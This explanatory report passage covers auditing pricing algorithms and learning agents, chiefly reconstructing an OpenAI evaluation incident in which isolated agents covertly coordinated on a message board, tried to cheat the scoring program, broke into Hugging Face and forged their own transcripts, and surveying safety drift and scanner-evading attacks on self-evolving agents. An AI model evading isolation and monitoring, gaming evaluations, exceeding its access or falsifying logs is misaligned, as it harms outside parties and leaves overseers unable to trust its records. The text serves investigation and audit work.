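Legal cases usually depend on whether competitors made an agreement, while an auditor wants to know how each program would react to a price cut. Under US antitrust law, it is not illegal for independent programs to arrive at similar prices without an agreement between the companies. Sellers whose programs learned to punish price cuts without anyone intending it could therefore keep prices high without breaking the law. Brazil's law also prohibits influencing competitors to adopt uniform commercial conduct.

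A pending Brazilian case against the airlines GOL and LATAM is closer to this problem than Aprix was, because it does not centre on a common software supplier. Investigators are examining whether pricing tools or market-data platforms could explain nearly identical fares on the same routes. Both airlines say they set fares independently. Italy's competition authority closed a broader investigation of airline pricing algorithms in December 2025 without finding that the algorithms had produced collusion.

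Rico (2026) reports on a proposed class action filed in June 2026 against petrol companies including Marathon and Circle K. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used pricing software called Kalibrate to coordinate high prices in California. These are only allegations so far, but the lawsuit may reveal internal records that the economists who studied Germany didn't have.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. This would be a forced-deviation audit like the laboratory ones described earlier. They argue that algorithms should be easier to examine than human cartels because the pricing rules are in the code. That is true of hand-written rules, but a learning program's code describes how it learns, and its pricing rule also depends on the data and rivals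 it has encountered. The authority would therefore have to test the trained program.

Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, said in 2018 that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, a company in a case of prohibited conduct might have to prove that its algorithm had not contributed. That would give companies a strong reason to test their software in advance and keep the results.

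### Reconstructing an incident from logs

Investigators had much better records of an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym and meant to keep its agents isolated from one another. Many of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and some later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

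The records show that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents divided up work, asked one another to hold off on certain actions, and tried to find a general way to cheat the evaluation's scoring program. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The investigators randomly selected 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this one. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

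Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. We can't infer from this how a typical agent would behave, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and these 533 had found the board and stayed there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some agents that saw the board and declined to join the attack.

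To check whether they had the relevant transcripts, the investigators randomly chose 100 messages and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. But many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board. Most transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI could supply.

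A harder problem was that agents had falsified some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained an action or result that differed from what had happened. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. But they were searching the same logs that the agents had tried to forge, so a successful forgery would have been the hardest to find. Their automated search also missed at least one case they already knew about. Auditors who expect agents to have any control over their own logs should keep a separate record that the agents can't reach.

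The investigators also couldn't read everything, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. It often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. METR says it can't rule out deliberate deception by the model. An investigator could measure some of these errors by adding transcripts with known events and counting how many of those events the model reports correctly.

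Detailed logs still can't replace experiments on copies of the agents. The other 95 per cent or so of the agents came from an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away after the incident. The investigators could learn from the logs what its agents had done and written, but they couldn't rerun the agents to see what they would have done with nobody else on the board.

They could not test directly whether impossible tasks had caused the behaviour either. OpenAI reports that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model before the incident. These were 22 per cent of all tasks, but 93 per cent of those agents discussed on the board. This strongly suggests that being stuck drew agents to the board, though part of the difference may be because agents with easier tasks finished and left.

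### What training contributed

METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI withheld some information about how it had trained and used the research model. OpenAI says its agents are supposed to work alone in most of their training, but in some of it they can delegate work to other agents and exchange messages. It believes the models generalised from this experience and started communicating where they weren't supposed to.

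The company's monitors found that unauthorised communication increased over a training run that contributed to the research model. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it. One test would be to train a similar model without the multi-agent tasks and see whether it still tried to contact other agents.

OpenAI's account describes reinforcement learning and multi-agent tasks. It doesn't mention population-based training or an archive of past policies, so it provides no evidence that either was used.

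The incident shows how a forecast based on the training design can go wrong. During training in May and June, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found and began using notes left by other agents. An analyst who knew only the intended design would have predicted the behaviour of agents without co-players, but some of these agents had them. An auditor of a population-trained system should therefore check which agents actually influenced one another in training, as well as what the matchmaking rule allowed.

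One OpenAI team saw message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the activity was. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the activity came on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so this result is weak evidence about how well the monitors would detect a new strategy.

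The setting also made a large difference, as it did for Tran and Yu's pricing agents. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions.

### Agents that keep changing

Some language-model agents also change after deployment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that use their own experience to update their memory, tools, procedures or weights. Such an agent proposes changes to itself, estimates how useful they are, and keeps some of them. This resembles selection in population-based training, although the candidates may be different notes or procedures for one agent rather than different policies.

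In a survey of 683 papers, Chen and colleagues describe a possible mechanism of drift. If the estimate of usefulness leaves out a safety requirement, the agent may keep changes that violate it, and these may accumulate. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made web-based and embodied agents less safe. They found little research on whether a repair still works once the agent starts learning again. They also discuss the OpenAI incident, which they say was not caused by self-evolution itself.

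Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, give a much more alarming assessment. They divide such systems into five components and five stages of change, and rate the threat to each of the 25 combinations. They rate 17 as critical, with no effective defence. These ratings are their own judgements, and the labels are inconsistent. They describe the threats to one component as critical in the summary but catastrophic in the chart.

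The measurements come from 40 attack scenarios on two open-source systems. In one system, Hermes, all 40 attacks made lasting changes through the agent's own updating process, while the security scanner blocked only one. These two results presumably come from separate tests, because a blocked attack could not have made a lasting change. They are good evidence that this scanner offered little protection, but they don't show how often a system in ordinary use would become unsafe, because the researchers chose the attacks.

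Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, go further and argue that a group of agents that keeps learning only from itself must become less safe. They represent human safety standards by an ideal distribution of outputs, $\pi^*$, and the state of all the agents at round $t$ by $\Theta_t$. If the agents receive no new information about human standards, then

$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

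where $I$ measures how much the agents' state reveals about those standards. The inequality means that this information can't increase, but it doesn't mean that the information must decrease. For example, agents that stopped changing would keep all of it.

The argument for a decline therefore depends on how the agents learn. In the paper's model, they train on a limited sample of their own outputs, so rare behaviour may be missing. Suppose a safe response makes up one in 10,000 outputs. A sample of 10,000 outputs will contain no example of it about 37 per cent of the time, and that round of training will then do nothing directly to preserve it. The response could be lost this way, but a neural network might still retain it because it shares weights with more common behaviour.

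Enforcement faded in this way in one of Tran and Yu's pricing agents, though that loss would have benefited customers. Under the theory, any behaviour that agents don't practise may fade, whether it is harmful or useful. An auditor of an agent that keeps learning should therefore test it after each round of updates on the same set of rare situations, including some that call for a safe response.
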